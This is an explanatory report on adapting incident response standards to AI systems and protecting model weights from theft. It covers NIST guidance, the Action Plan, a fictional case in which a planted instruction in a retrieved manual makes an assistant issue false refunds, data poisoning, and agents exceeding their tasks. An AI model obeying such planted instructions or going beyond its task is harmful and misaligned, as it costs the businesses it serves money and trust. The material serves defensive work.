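# AI incident response standards and the protection of AI models from theft

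## Incident response, model weights and the agencies involved

Incident response is the organised work of preparing for, detecting, containing, recovering from and learning from harmful events in computer systems. Companies and governments have done this for decades, mostly against hackers. Artificial intelligence complicates the work because an AI system can cause harm without an intruder and can also be a target for theft, since an intruder can steal a trained model by copying the file that holds it.

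In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the technical guidance that American security teams use, to include AI in the standards for incident response. It also asked several departments to help American developers protect their AI from hackers and insiders.

### One stolen password

Suppose an accounts clerk types her password into a fake login page. Her employer's response team prepared for this long ago. Its members know who may lock an account at three in the morning without asking permission, the company's systems log who signed in and from where, and someone keeps a list of phone numbers off the network. Then an alert shows that the clerk's account has signed in from a country where the firm has no staff and is downloading customer files. An analyst phones the clerk and learns that she was asleep,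 so the team treats the alert as an incident.

Now the team has to find out how far the intruder got, including which files he opened and whether he set up a rule that forwards the clerk's mail to him or registered his own phone for the second login check. The team disables the account and ends every open session, because a new password alone may leave an existing session running. It deletes any forwarding rule or extra phone, gives the clerk new credentials, restores any files the intruder altered, and gives the lawyers a list of exposed customers so they can work out whom the firm must notify. A week or two later, everyone meets to discuss why the fake page worked, and the firm may replace its passwords with hardware keys.

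NIST's main guidance on incident response is Special Publication 800-61. According to the abstract of the 2012 edition, a response capability is needed to detect incidents rapidly, limit the loss, deal with the weaknesses that the attacker exploited, and restore service. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the document from a 1991 forerunner through the first edition in 2004 to revision 3 in April 2025. Earlier editions helped organisations build a response team where they had none. Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), ties incident response to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which sorts all security work into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. According to NIST, all six play a part in incident response. On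 that view, the clerk's employer was already doing incident response when it decided who could lock an account (Govern) and listed which systems held customer files (Identify).

The case ends tolerably because the firm can make the stolen password useless by locking the account. It can't do the same for customer files or AI models once they are stolen.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

SP 800-61 is a voluntary standard for private firms. It describes good practice, but no law requires them to follow it, and NIST cannot fine them for ignoring it. Firms face pressure to follow it when someone with leverage over them expects them to.

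Buyers can give suppliers a direct reason to follow NIST's guidance on incident response. The US Defense Department assesses the security of its contractors, and the assessment text on incident handling, reproduced in Truyo's *IR.L2-3.6.1*, refers them to NIST's SP 800-61. Suppliers that want the work have to satisfy the assessor. NIST has also announced an agreement for its AI centre to support the evaluation of AI during procurement with the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency of the federal government. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

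Auditors can use a published standard instead of inventing their own criteria. Cyber insurers ask applicants about their security and may charge more or decline cover if the answers are poor. A customer who sues over a breach can cite the standard as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, and a firm that followed it can cite it in its own defence, though the judge need not accept either argument.

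Standards take time to be adopted, and some may never be. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) earlier persuaded technology vendors to commit to "secure by design" principles, but CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* reports that some critics saw this as little more than a non-binding promise in place of regulation. The same criticism applies to any standard that no buyer, insurer or court has yet adopted. Much of the guidance on AI incidents is at an even earlier stage. NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 for AI but has set no deadline, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

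### What a developer has that is worth stealing

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one step of the model's calculation influences the next. During training, the developer's software feeds the model enormous amounts of text, code or images. It repeatedly measures how far the model's output is from the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. What the model can do after training depends on the final values of the weights.

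A leading AI model's weights are very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. Training takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the developer also pays for salaries and earlier failed experiments. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Anyone with a stolen copy of the weights and suitable hardware can also run the model without an account, usage limits or monitoring by the developer, and can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. In the Action Plan, the White House presents some of these properties as benefits of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. It notes that startups can use these models without depending on a closed provider, and that they suit businesses whose data is too sensitive to send to one. (The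 text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents.) The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer. Theft permanently removes that choice, because the developer can't lock a file on someone else's machine. The developer may not even notice the theft, since its own copy still works.

Weights are the most compact prize, but a developer has other things to protect:

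- **Training code and methods.** These are the recipes, including the knowledge of what failed. A rival who has them can skip much of the trial and error, and some of them can leave the building in an employee's head.
- **Data.** The developer has collected and cleaned its training material, and has often paid people to write or grade examples.
- **Hidden reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate working before they answer. Developers often show users only a summary, partly because a competitor could train its own model on the full text (training one model on another's outputs is called distillation).
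- **Unreleased capabilities.** A developer's best model may be one that the public has never seen, still under test and perhaps without the safeguards it will have at release.

Observers disagree about how well developers guard all this. LawAI, a legal research organisation, welcomed the Action Plan's attention to security at the leading laboratories. It cited Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, in which he argued that these laboratories could not keep their weights and "algorithmic secrets" from China or other rivals. Aschenbrenner had seen one laboratory from the inside, as a former OpenAI employee, but he wrote in 2024, and his judgement is weaker evidence than a security test would be.

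### What the Action Plan recommends

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 recommended actions, and NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that over 25 of them name NIST directly. The plan directs federal agencies and puts no duty on private companies.

The plan's recommendation on incident response appears under the heading "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response". It calls on NIST, including its AI centre, to "partner with the AI and cybersecurity industries" so that the standards, response frameworks, best practices and technical capabilities of incident response teams include AI. The plan's example of a capability is the fly-away kit, the portable equipment that responders carry to a victim's site. The White House wanted planning in place to keep the effect on critical services small "if systems fail", a reason that extends beyond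 hacking.

Under the same passage, CISA is also to amend the incident response playbooks for federal agencies. The amended playbooks would require an agency's head of information security to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy official and NIST's AI centre. The defence, homeland security and intelligence authorities are to encourage responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities.

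The plan's recommendation on theft is a single action in a separate section, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NIST's AI centre and other appropriate members of the intelligence community are to work with leading American developers so that companies can "actively protect AI innovations" against hackers, insiders and other security risks. Cybersecurity Dive's summary of this passage mentioned only hackers, but insiders matter too because an employee with access to the weights doesn't need to break in.

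Under this wording, the companies do the protecting and the government helps. The action does not mention "weights" or define "innovations", although the paragraph above it mentions risks to American AI companies, talent, intellectual property and systems. It also sets no target level of security for the commercial laboratories, where the leading models are made. The White House's omission looks deliberate, because the plan requires data centres for military and intelligence use to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

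It was uncertain from the start whether the agencies could even provide the help. Cybersecurity Dive noted that NIST was losing AI and cyber researchers and that CISA had laid off staff.

### The agencies and their new names

NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce. It develops measurement methods, technical standards and guidance, and it is not a regulator.

NIST's AI centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under both of these later names, its role has been much the same, as the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. NIST's *Center for Advancing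 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary. In March 2026 NIST listed protecting US AI from adversaries among the centre's focus areas.

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises companies that run critical infrastructure such as power and water. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers intelligence from foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which worked with CAISSI and CISA in October 2026 on guidance for incidents with AI agents.

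The new names come from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their official communications, websites and policy documents. The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines SI as the technologies that already fall under "artificial intelligence" in federal law, at least until the president or Congress changes the definition. Elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human, but a federal document on "SI incidents" covers ordinary chatbots too. Agencies do not have to rewrite older documents, so both sets of terms will stay in use, sometimes for the same office.

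### AI as target and AI as source

At the May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon of NIST proposed separating attacks on AI systems from incidents in which an AI system's use or failure causes the harm (*AI Incident Management*, 2026).

A playbook from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with companies, defines an AI cybersecurity incident as any occurrence that puts at risk, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI enables or creates, or of the information stored on any of them. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something, integrity means that nobody has tampered with it, and availability means that it works when its users need it. An event that "imminently jeopardizes" one of these properties counts even if it causes no damage, so a developer that catches an intruder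 on the server holding its model weights has an incident before any data has left.

Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an example, and it fits the definition because the thief breaches confidentiality, even though the model goes on working exactly as before. They also list data poisoning, in which an attacker breaches integrity by planting material in the training data so that the model learns something its developer never intended.

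An AI-induced incident is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm other than by compromising those security properties. Raunak and Cihon suggest that NIST might limit the harms in scope, for instance to national security and public safety. Their examples include a person using a model to help create a bioweapon and a system failing while it helps to run critical infrastructure, both of which can happen without a break-in.

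The same damage can occur whether an AI system is the target of an attack or the source of the harm. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might delete a company's customer records. The agent was the target if an outsider hid instructions in an email it read (a prompt injection), but the source if it misread its task. The people who find the records missing may not know at first which happened.

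Model theft can also involve both kinds of incident. A criminal who steals a model and uses it to attack a hospital has caused a cybersecurity incident at the developer and an AI-induced one at the hospital. Copying a model through its outputs, known as distillation, is harder to classify. When a threat actor uses distillation to train an uncensored version of a model, Raunak and Cihon list this under malicious use rather than model theft.

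## Why ordinary incident response falls short for AI systems

When an accounts clerk's password is stolen, the response team can usually find the intruder in the sign-in log, shut him out by locking the account, and restore clean files from backups. The team can then confirm the repair by checking that the old password no longer works. All of this is harder when the affected system is an AI model, and harder still when the model can act through other software.

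The report of NIST's May 2026 workshop covers gaps in preparedness and response, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). In a passage that MeriTalk quotes, NIST warned that response life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI. Responders usually divide that life cycle into four phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and review. NIST now groups the same work under six functions, but the older phases are still the common terms and make it easier to see what changes for AI.

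### Attacks that arrive as text

A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has looked up as one run of text. Developers train models to give the operator's words priority, but no training method is fully reliable, so a model may follow an instruction planted in a document. It may be impossible to prevent this completely. Apostol Vassilev of NIST has proved that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adaptive attack, according to his biography in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme of the May workshop.

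Security teams mostly monitor networks, individual machines (endpoints) and sign-ins. If an AI agent reads an email containing a planted instruction and sends a customer list to a stranger, the usual tools record an authorised program using its own credentials to contact a mail server, as it routinely does. The planted instruction contains no malware for a scanner to detect. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) notes that neither the injected prompt nor the unauthorised tool call appears in a firewall log.

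RockCyber, the consultancy of the security specialist Kyriakos Lambros, recommends also recording the prompts, each run of the model, the tools it calls and any change to its stored memory. It takes this list from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Responders at Microsoft also watch for odd patterns in the output, jumps in user complaints, and shifts in the scores from classifiers, the smaller models that check output for harmful content. A company that collects none of this may first hear of an incident from its customers or on social media. By then, a gap in a classifier may have let through thousands of harmful answers.

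ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop also wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of what happens between the prompt and the action. These records are useful but need careful interpretation, because the reasoning a model writes out does not always reflect what produced its answer. A record of an action, such as the agent's call to the refund system at 10:42, is firmer evidence.

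After an alert, the team has to decide what kind of incident it has and how severe it is. The usual categories are breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions may breach none of them, so the report gets filed under "other", where Microsoft's responders say it is easy to miss. Counting affected records isn't enough to judge severity either, because one wrong answer about a drug dose matters more than a thousand wrong answers to trivia questions.

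### Cutting off an agent

Containment usually means isolating something with clear boundaries, such as a laptop, a server or an account. An agent's boundaries are harder to find. It may run on one machine but hold credentials for the company's email, customer database and payment service. If responders unplug the machine, anyone who has copied the credentials can still use them, and other services may continue jobs the agent has already given them. To stop this, responders have to revoke the agent's authorisation at each service.

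Incident responders can only revoke access they know about. Robert Saul runs the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps cloud customers respond to incidents. His *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026) lists six kinds of "non-human identity" that AI systems create, including service accounts, keys for connecting to other software and trust relationships between agents. He reports that these never appear in responders' inventories. When an attacker takes one, the team can't tell what it gave access to, what its normal use looked like, how to revoke it or which part of the business will stop once it's revoked. Saul wants every such identity to have a named human owner and a revocation procedure that someone has tried.

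NIST took a similar approach in October 2026, when it set out ten design principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. Agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials, so investigators can't tell which agent acted or for whom. NIST concedes that existing technology does not fully meet all ten principles.

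Revocation can also go wrong. Saul describes customers who improvise, killing an agent halfway through a job and corrupting the data it was updating, or rolling back a model and breaking the services that depend on it. Sometimes the response does more damage than the attacker. He recommends a decision tree for each component that lists the options, the harm each would do to the business, and who has the authority to accept that harm.

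RockCyber's playbook lists containment steps that are milder than switching everything off. A company can restrict certain users, limit how often anyone may query the model, disable one feature, prohibit one kind of use, or shut down the model. Someone has to authorize these steps beforehand because otherwise, the playbook says, responders will need a meeting before they can act.

Deciding how much of this to automate involves a tradeoff between speed and the risk of mistakes. According to MeriTalk, workshop participants warned that attacks and agent failures may move faster than people can react. But RockCyber cites research suggesting that a fully automatic response needs about 99% confidence to avoid disabling critical systems by mistake, and therefore has a person make the containment decision. A sensible division is to let software take the steps that are easy to undo, such as suspending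 one permission for ten minutes, and to leave the shutdown to a person.

### How many replays it takes

After containing an ordinary incident, the team restores clean files, installs a patch and repeats the action that caused the problem. If the problem doesn't recur, the patch works. With an AI system, the team first has to find out which part to repair, because several faults produce the same bad answers. If an attacker has planted text in a document store, removing the document and rebuilding the search index may be enough. If the text is in the assistant's memory, the team has to purge that memory.

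Poisoned training data is the worst case because deleting the bad examples does not undo the changes they have already made to the model's weights. The developer has to restore a version from before the poisoning, if it kept one and knows when the poisoning happened, or retrain the model.

Testing a language model after an incident is difficult because its answers can vary. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks among them partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a harmful one the next. Engineers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but even at zero, many commercial services don't give identical answers every time. Testing at zero also means testing a different system from the one customers were using.

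If a failure appears in 1 run out of 200 and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is 0.995^*n*. That chance is 90% after 20 replays and still 37% after 200, the number in which the failure would appear once on average. To bring it down to 5%, the team needs about 598 replays (*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995). To bring it down to 1%, they need 919.

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 200 runs, an investigator trying to confirm a customer's complaint needs 598 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. After a repair, 598 clean runs let an engineer say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 200, but not that it is zero. A repair that only reduced the rate to 1 in 2,000 would pass the same test 74% of the time, and ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take nearly 6,000 clean runs.

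All this assumes that the replays match the conditions in which the failure occurred. If a document that has since been deleted caused the failure, replays without that document are not evidence of what happened, no matter how many of them run without failing.

For these reasons Microsoft's responders don't treat a single successful test as proof that a fix works. In the first hour they block known bad inputs or restrict access. Over the next day they extend the blocks to related cases, and they change the classifier or the model only after that. After each stage they watch the system for a while under varied conditions. They regard lists of blocked phrases as a stopgap, since attackers reword their inputs.

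### Evidence that someone has to record in advance

Much of the evidence on an ordinary server survives until investigators can copy the disk and examine it. But the state that produced an AI system's answer may last only until the next request, after which a disk image cannot recover it.

To reconstruct one answer, investigators need the model version, the full prompt (including the operator's instructions, which the user never saw), the sampling settings, the retrieved documents as they were at the time, the contents of memory, and the available tools and what they returned. Lambros calls this a "reproducibility envelope". Even a complete envelope doesn't guarantee the same answer again, but it shows what happened and lets the team rerun the case under the same conditions to estimate how often it fails.

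On timing, Saul writes, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." RockCyber has teams copy poisoned memory before purging it, because purging it first would destroy their evidence.

ExecutiveGov notes that model providers, resellers and cloud companies can each hold part of the evidence, so a company investigating an incident may not have all the records. Customers also type personal details into chatbots, and developers often keep few logs for that reason. Microsoft's responders want companies to settle this privacy problem before an incident. Keeping more logs adds a risk, since a thief may find a large store of private conversations worth stealing.

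### A poisoned manual, hour by hour

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) includes a fictional case in which an attacker plants text in the FAQ of a call-centre assistant, which begins telling everyone that returns are free. The warehouse receives more returns than it can handle. The model's developer reports that the model is working normally, the firm that adapted it finds nothing in its logs, and the retailer suspends its AI without learning the cause. The invented case below has a similar cause and adds times and counts.

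An appliance retailer's AI assistant answers 6,000 questions a day about deliveries, or 250 an hour around the clock. For each question, a search step picks passages from 12,000 documents and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant can refund up to $100 for a late delivery without human approval.

At 09:00 on Monday, someone using a supplier's stolen login uploads a washing-machine manual filled with words about deliveries, so the search step attaches it to every delivery question. One paragraph is an instruction to the assistant to refund $80 whether or not the order was late. The model follows it in one run out of 200, which comes to 30 wrong refunds a day.

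| Step | Ordinary plan | Adapted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Wednesday 09:00. A bookkeeper finds 60 refunds, worth $4,800, for orders that arrived on time. | Monday 13:00. A rule that compares refunds with delivery records raises an alert at the fifth mismatch, after $400. |
| Containment | Wednesday 11:00. The team takes the assistant offline, and phone staff face 6,000 extra questions a day. | Monday 13:10. The duty officer withdraws the assistant's permission to issue refunds. It keeps answering questions, and staff approve refunds by hand. |
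| Analysis | Sign-in and network logs look normal. A developer replays one question 20 times and gets 20 correct answers. | Monday 14:30. The logs show a washing-machine manual attached to questions about fridges. An analyst opens it and finds the paragraph. |
| Recovery | Wednesday 17:00. The team restores Tuesday night's backup, which contains the manual. | Monday 16:00. The team copies the document store and logs, removes the manual, rebuilds the index, disables the supplier's login and checks its other uploads. |
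| Testing | One test question gets a correct answer. | Monday evening. Engineers run 600 replays on an isolated copy with the manual still in it. |
| Closure | Friday 09:00. The bookkeeper finds about 50 more refunds, and the team starts again. | Tuesday of the following week, after seven days of watching. |

By Friday, the ordinary plan has left the retailer with about 112 wrong refunds, worth nearly $9,000, and six hours without the assistant. The developer's 20 correct answers were unsurprising, because 20 replays miss a failure this rare nine times out of ten. Using the backup was also reasonable, since it would have worked if an intruder had damaged files on Wednesday morning, but nobody knew that the trouble had started on Monday.

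Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets a target of at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if the cause is still unknown. The adapted plan also meets this target, since withdrawing the refund permission took ten minutes and destroyed no evidence.

On Monday evening the engineers make two repairs. They add a filter for instructions hidden in uploaded documents and test it with the 600 replays, which take 40 minutes when run one after another at four seconds each. They also change the refund system so that it checks the delivery record itself and blocks the refund if the order was on time. That check is ordinary code outside the model and gives the same answer every time, so a few ordinary tests are enough.

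The team restores the refund permission on Tuesday at 10:00 and spends the next week counting the refund attempts that the new check blocks. The assistant answers 42,000 questions in that time. If the team had missed another poisoned document that worked once in 2,000 runs, they could expect about 21 blocked attempts.

The invented numbers favour the adapted plan, and an attacker who tried to take more would have set off alarms sooner under either plan. A clever team with an ordinary plan might also have thought of the supplier uploads, but it would still have had no record of which documents the assistant had read.

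### The Drift token theft

A documented case from August 2025 at first looks like a real example of this scenario. It involved Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. The connection used OAuth tokens, strings of characters that let one program act inside another without a password.

Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export data from companies'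 Salesforce systems. The attacker counted the accounts, users and support cases, then exported the records in bulk and searched them for passwords and cloud access keys that might open other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token. At the time, Salesloft believed customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August Google's team reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

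In these accounts, the attacker broke into a software company and stole credentials without tricking the chat agent or tampering with its model. He could have done the same with tokens from a calendar app. The useful evidence was in Salesforce's ordinary logs, which survived even though he deleted his query jobs. Prompt logs would not have revealed the theft. The advice to customers was also ordinary: look for odd activity, revoke and replace credentials, and search support tickets for passwords.

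The case does bear on AI in one respect, because companies give an assistant many tokens so that it can reach more systems and be more useful. The thief used the tokens from his own machines, so a customer could not have stopped him by shutting down every computer running Drift. Revoking the tokens worked, and a complete list of them would have shown the wider exposure before 28 August.

### A new discipline or the old one

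Saul told the May workshop that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline". He sees it as the same planning cycle applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. The Drift case supports his view. But he also writes in his abstract that every phase "requires rethinking". He lists failures that he thinks have no equivalent in traditional IT, such as poisoned data and silent changes in a model's behaviour.

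Lambros, who directs AI standards at the security company Zenity, rejects both the idea that existing plans cover AI and the idea that everyone should start over. He argues that each phase has one specific crack, which agents widen until the plan stops working:

- in detection, the signals move into the model's reasoning;
- in containment, responders have to limit what the agent is authorised to do, and not which part of the network it can reach;
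- in recovery, the team has to produce evidence for those who oversee the system as well as a repaired system;
- in forensics, the investigation collapses if nobody captured the reproducibility envelope.

James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, goes further and describes a "fundamentally new challenge", because AI infrastructure is short-lived, complicated and often unlogged. He proposes a draft framework for investigating attacks on this infrastructure, though such investigations are still work for incident responders.

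In practice, these three men disagree less than their slogans suggest. Saul and Lambros both want prompt logs kept and containment powers agreed in advance. Saul also wants a list of the agent's credentials. All three work for firms that sell security or cloud services, and their abstracts contain no measurements of whether adapted plans shorten incidents. According to his slides, Alex Nelson, who co-wrote NIST's guidance, asked the workshop a better question: which example incidents justify new guidance?

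The Japan AI Safety Institute also keeps the existing cycle and adds two measures to it. Observability is how far an organisation can follow the system's decisions, internal state and data in real time, and controllability is how far it can confine damage to the part that has gone wrong. The ideal is to have both, and a system with neither is unmanaged. An organisation with only observability can see the damage but can't contain it, while one with only controllability tends to overreact, like the retailer that took its whole assistant offline because it couldn't find the cause.

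This is a useful way to find the weak spot in a plan before an incident. For the longer term, the institute proposes an "AI as an Incident Judge" that would work out the cause, choose the smallest sufficient containment and learn from each case. This proposal is more doubtful. Its only support is a set of hypothetical scenarios in which the judge succeeds. The judge would also have to read the attacker's text, so the attacker could try to inject instructions into the judge too.

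The strongest argument for a new kind of incident response comes from incidents with no attacker. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, and its partner BNH.AI analysed 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021. They found that 95% were unintentional (Brennen, 2026, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*). These involved such things as discrimination, user error, or data that had drifted away from what the system was built for.

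The sample has serious limits, and the 95% can't serve as an estimate for 2026. Every case came from public media reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a biased hiring tool than about a stolen model whose owner keeps quiet or hasn't noticed. The period also ends before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so it misses most of the history of prompt injection and of agents with access to company systems. A share of incidents also doesn't measure how much harm each one did. Better records are scarce. According to NIST, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told its workshop that AI incident reports often rely on second-hand accounts and leave out details of the systems involved.

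Even a much lower figure would be a problem for a security team that responds only to intrusions. If a faulty update causes an assistant to give bad medical advice, no one has broken in, the sign-in logs look normal, and it may not be clear whose job it is to respond. To address this, Brennen recommends that an organisation's policy name who takes part in the response and who makes the decisions, and that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it is deployed. It can take weeks to understand why such a system failed, and the plan covers what to do with it in the meantime.

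## How incident response standards are being revised for AI

NIST published revision 3 of SP 800-61 in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan asked it to bring AI into incident response standards. Revision 3 covers AI very little, but it replaces the old step-by-step guide with a table of numbered outcomes, to which NIST can add lines on AI without rewriting the rest.

### From a cycle to a table

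Revision 2, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases, from preparation to a review whose lessons helped the team prepare for the next incident. According to Nelson and colleagues, this made sense when incidents were rare and narrow in scope and a team could usually finish its work in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so a team that waits until the final review to share its lessons may share them too late to be useful.

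Revision 3 is a profile of CSF 2.0. The framework lists outcomes that a secure organisation should achieve, and the profile sets priorities among them for incident response. The Govern, Identify and Protect functions cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The Improvement category, part of Identify, collects lessons from all six functions at any time, including during an incident.

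Each outcome has its own row, such as RS.MI-01 for containing incidents (RS stands for Respond and MI for mitigation). Each row has a priority of high, medium or low, depending on how directly the outcome supports incident response. It may also hold numbered recommendations (R), considerations (C), which an organisation should think about doing, and notes (N). If a security manager cites RS.MI-01.C1 in a plan or contract, everyone can find the same sentence about automatic containment.

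NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 deliberately leaves out detailed instructions for carrying out a response. It explains that methods change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for one fixed document to keep up. AI products change even faster, and NIST took thirteen years to replace Revision 2. An AI guide in the same style would probably state what responders should achieve and leave the commands and settings to playbooks that others write.

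Recommendation GV.RM-03.R1 calls for decisions during an incident to take account of the organisation's other risks, and it lists AI among them, alongside privacy, safety and reputation. The document doesn't explain how an AI risk would change those decisions.

### What AI could add to three rows

The right-hand column below shows the kind of text that AI would call for. The wording is illustrative and does not come from NIST.

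| Row in revision 3 | Current text, in short | Possible addition for AI |
|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-07, data inventories (medium priority) | Record the classification, owner and location of data, so that responders can tell what an incident may have involved. | Record which datasets, including customers' inputs, trained each version of a model. |
| RS.AN-07, evidence (high priority) | Keep evidence under the organisation's retention policy. Consider the cost of the hardware and software needed to read it later. | Keep the prompt, retrieved documents and tool results behind a disputed answer. Agree with the provider how long the same model version will stay available. |
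| RS.MI-01, containment (high priority) | Consider automatic steps, such as moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. Let staff choose steps by hand as well. | Consider suspending an agent's credentials automatically at every service it can reach. Save a list of its unfinished jobs. |

An ordinary data inventory lets a responder find a file and its owner. If someone has poisoned the file, the responder also needs to know which models have been trained on it, and the inventory won't show that unless somebody recorded the link during training.

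In the evidence row, Nelson and colleagues were thinking of old files that nobody has the software to open. Rented models raise a similar problem. A company may save every prompt and still be unable to rerun the case because the provider has withdrawn that version of the model. Only the provider can keep the version available, so the company has to ask for this in the contract.

Some priorities might also need to change. Nelson and colleagues give medium priority to keeping logs (PR.PS-04) and to putting security requirements, including incident disclosure, into supplier contracts (GV.SC-05). Both probably deserve high priority for a company that rents its model, because the evidence is short-lived and the supplier may hold much of it. Nelson and colleagues encourage organisations to adjust the priorities, so a company can make this change now.

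### The workshop and the roadmap

NIST began responding to the Action Plan's request with a one-day workshop on 14 May 2026. According to MeriTalk, more than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society took part. NIST held one session on attacks on AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction, the same division it uses in its definitions. In the afternoon, two pairs of breakout groups spent an hour on the same two subjects.

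Raunak and Cihon presented NIST's preliminary plan, which had two workstreams. One would update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI, and the other would write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. They asked the audience whether the existing guidance was sufficient, whether the resulting incidents were any different, and whether NIST should write anything else.

NIST responded in November 2026 with Internal Report 8621. The two workstreams may become parts of a revised SP 800-61. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

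Under the legal definition in revision 3, an incident must either (A) threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, or (B) violate law, security policy or acceptable use policy. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant tells a patient to take ten times the right dose. If an attacker planted the figure in a document that the assistant reads, part A would apply because the attacker compromised the system's integrity. If the model made a mistake on its own, the event may not count as an incident. Part B may cover an employee who uses a chatbot against company rules, but it usually won't cover a model's mistake.

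A Part B could help the hospital with questions its security team isn't equipped to answer, such as who judges the medical harm, how to find other patients who got the same advice, and what evidence would justify switching the assistant back on. NIST still has to decide which harms to include. Raunak and Cihon suggested including only harms to national security and public safety, which would leave out most cases of, say, a biased hiring tool. MeriTalk's description of Part B doesn't mention that limit.

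Dividing the guidance in two has a drawback, because the hospital has to act before it knows which kind of incident it is facing. Under either part, it would need to withdraw the dosage feature and save the logs in the first hour. NIST could deal with this by starting both parts with the same steps.

NIST's other plans go beyond what Raunak and Cihon sketched in May:

- **Logs.** NIST may update SP 800-92, its guidance on managing logs, or add resources to it. The new material would cover events in a model's life cycle (such as a new version going live), telemetry, the origins of data and models, and forensic evidence.
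- **Agents.** A separate document would offer voluntary principles for cases where highly capable agents go beyond their task during training or evaluation. This description fits the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026.
- **Sharing and tracing.** NIST plans to look at what AI incident reports should contain, and to set out common ways of tracing what an AI system did. ExecutiveGov adds that the first of these could lead to changes in SP 800-150, on sharing threat information.
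- **People.** A community of interest, open to many kinds of organisation, would exchange lessons and run tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through a staged incident. A narrower body, Task Group 8, would bring together organisations that develop or test highly capable agents.

The work on logs may be the most useful item here, because much evidence disappears unless someone records it in advance. It's also the least exciting, and storing logs costs money every month, even when nothing goes wrong.

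Parts of the roadmap were out of date when it appeared. According to MeriTalk, NIST "plans to convene" Task Group 8, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of the group had already commented on the October document.

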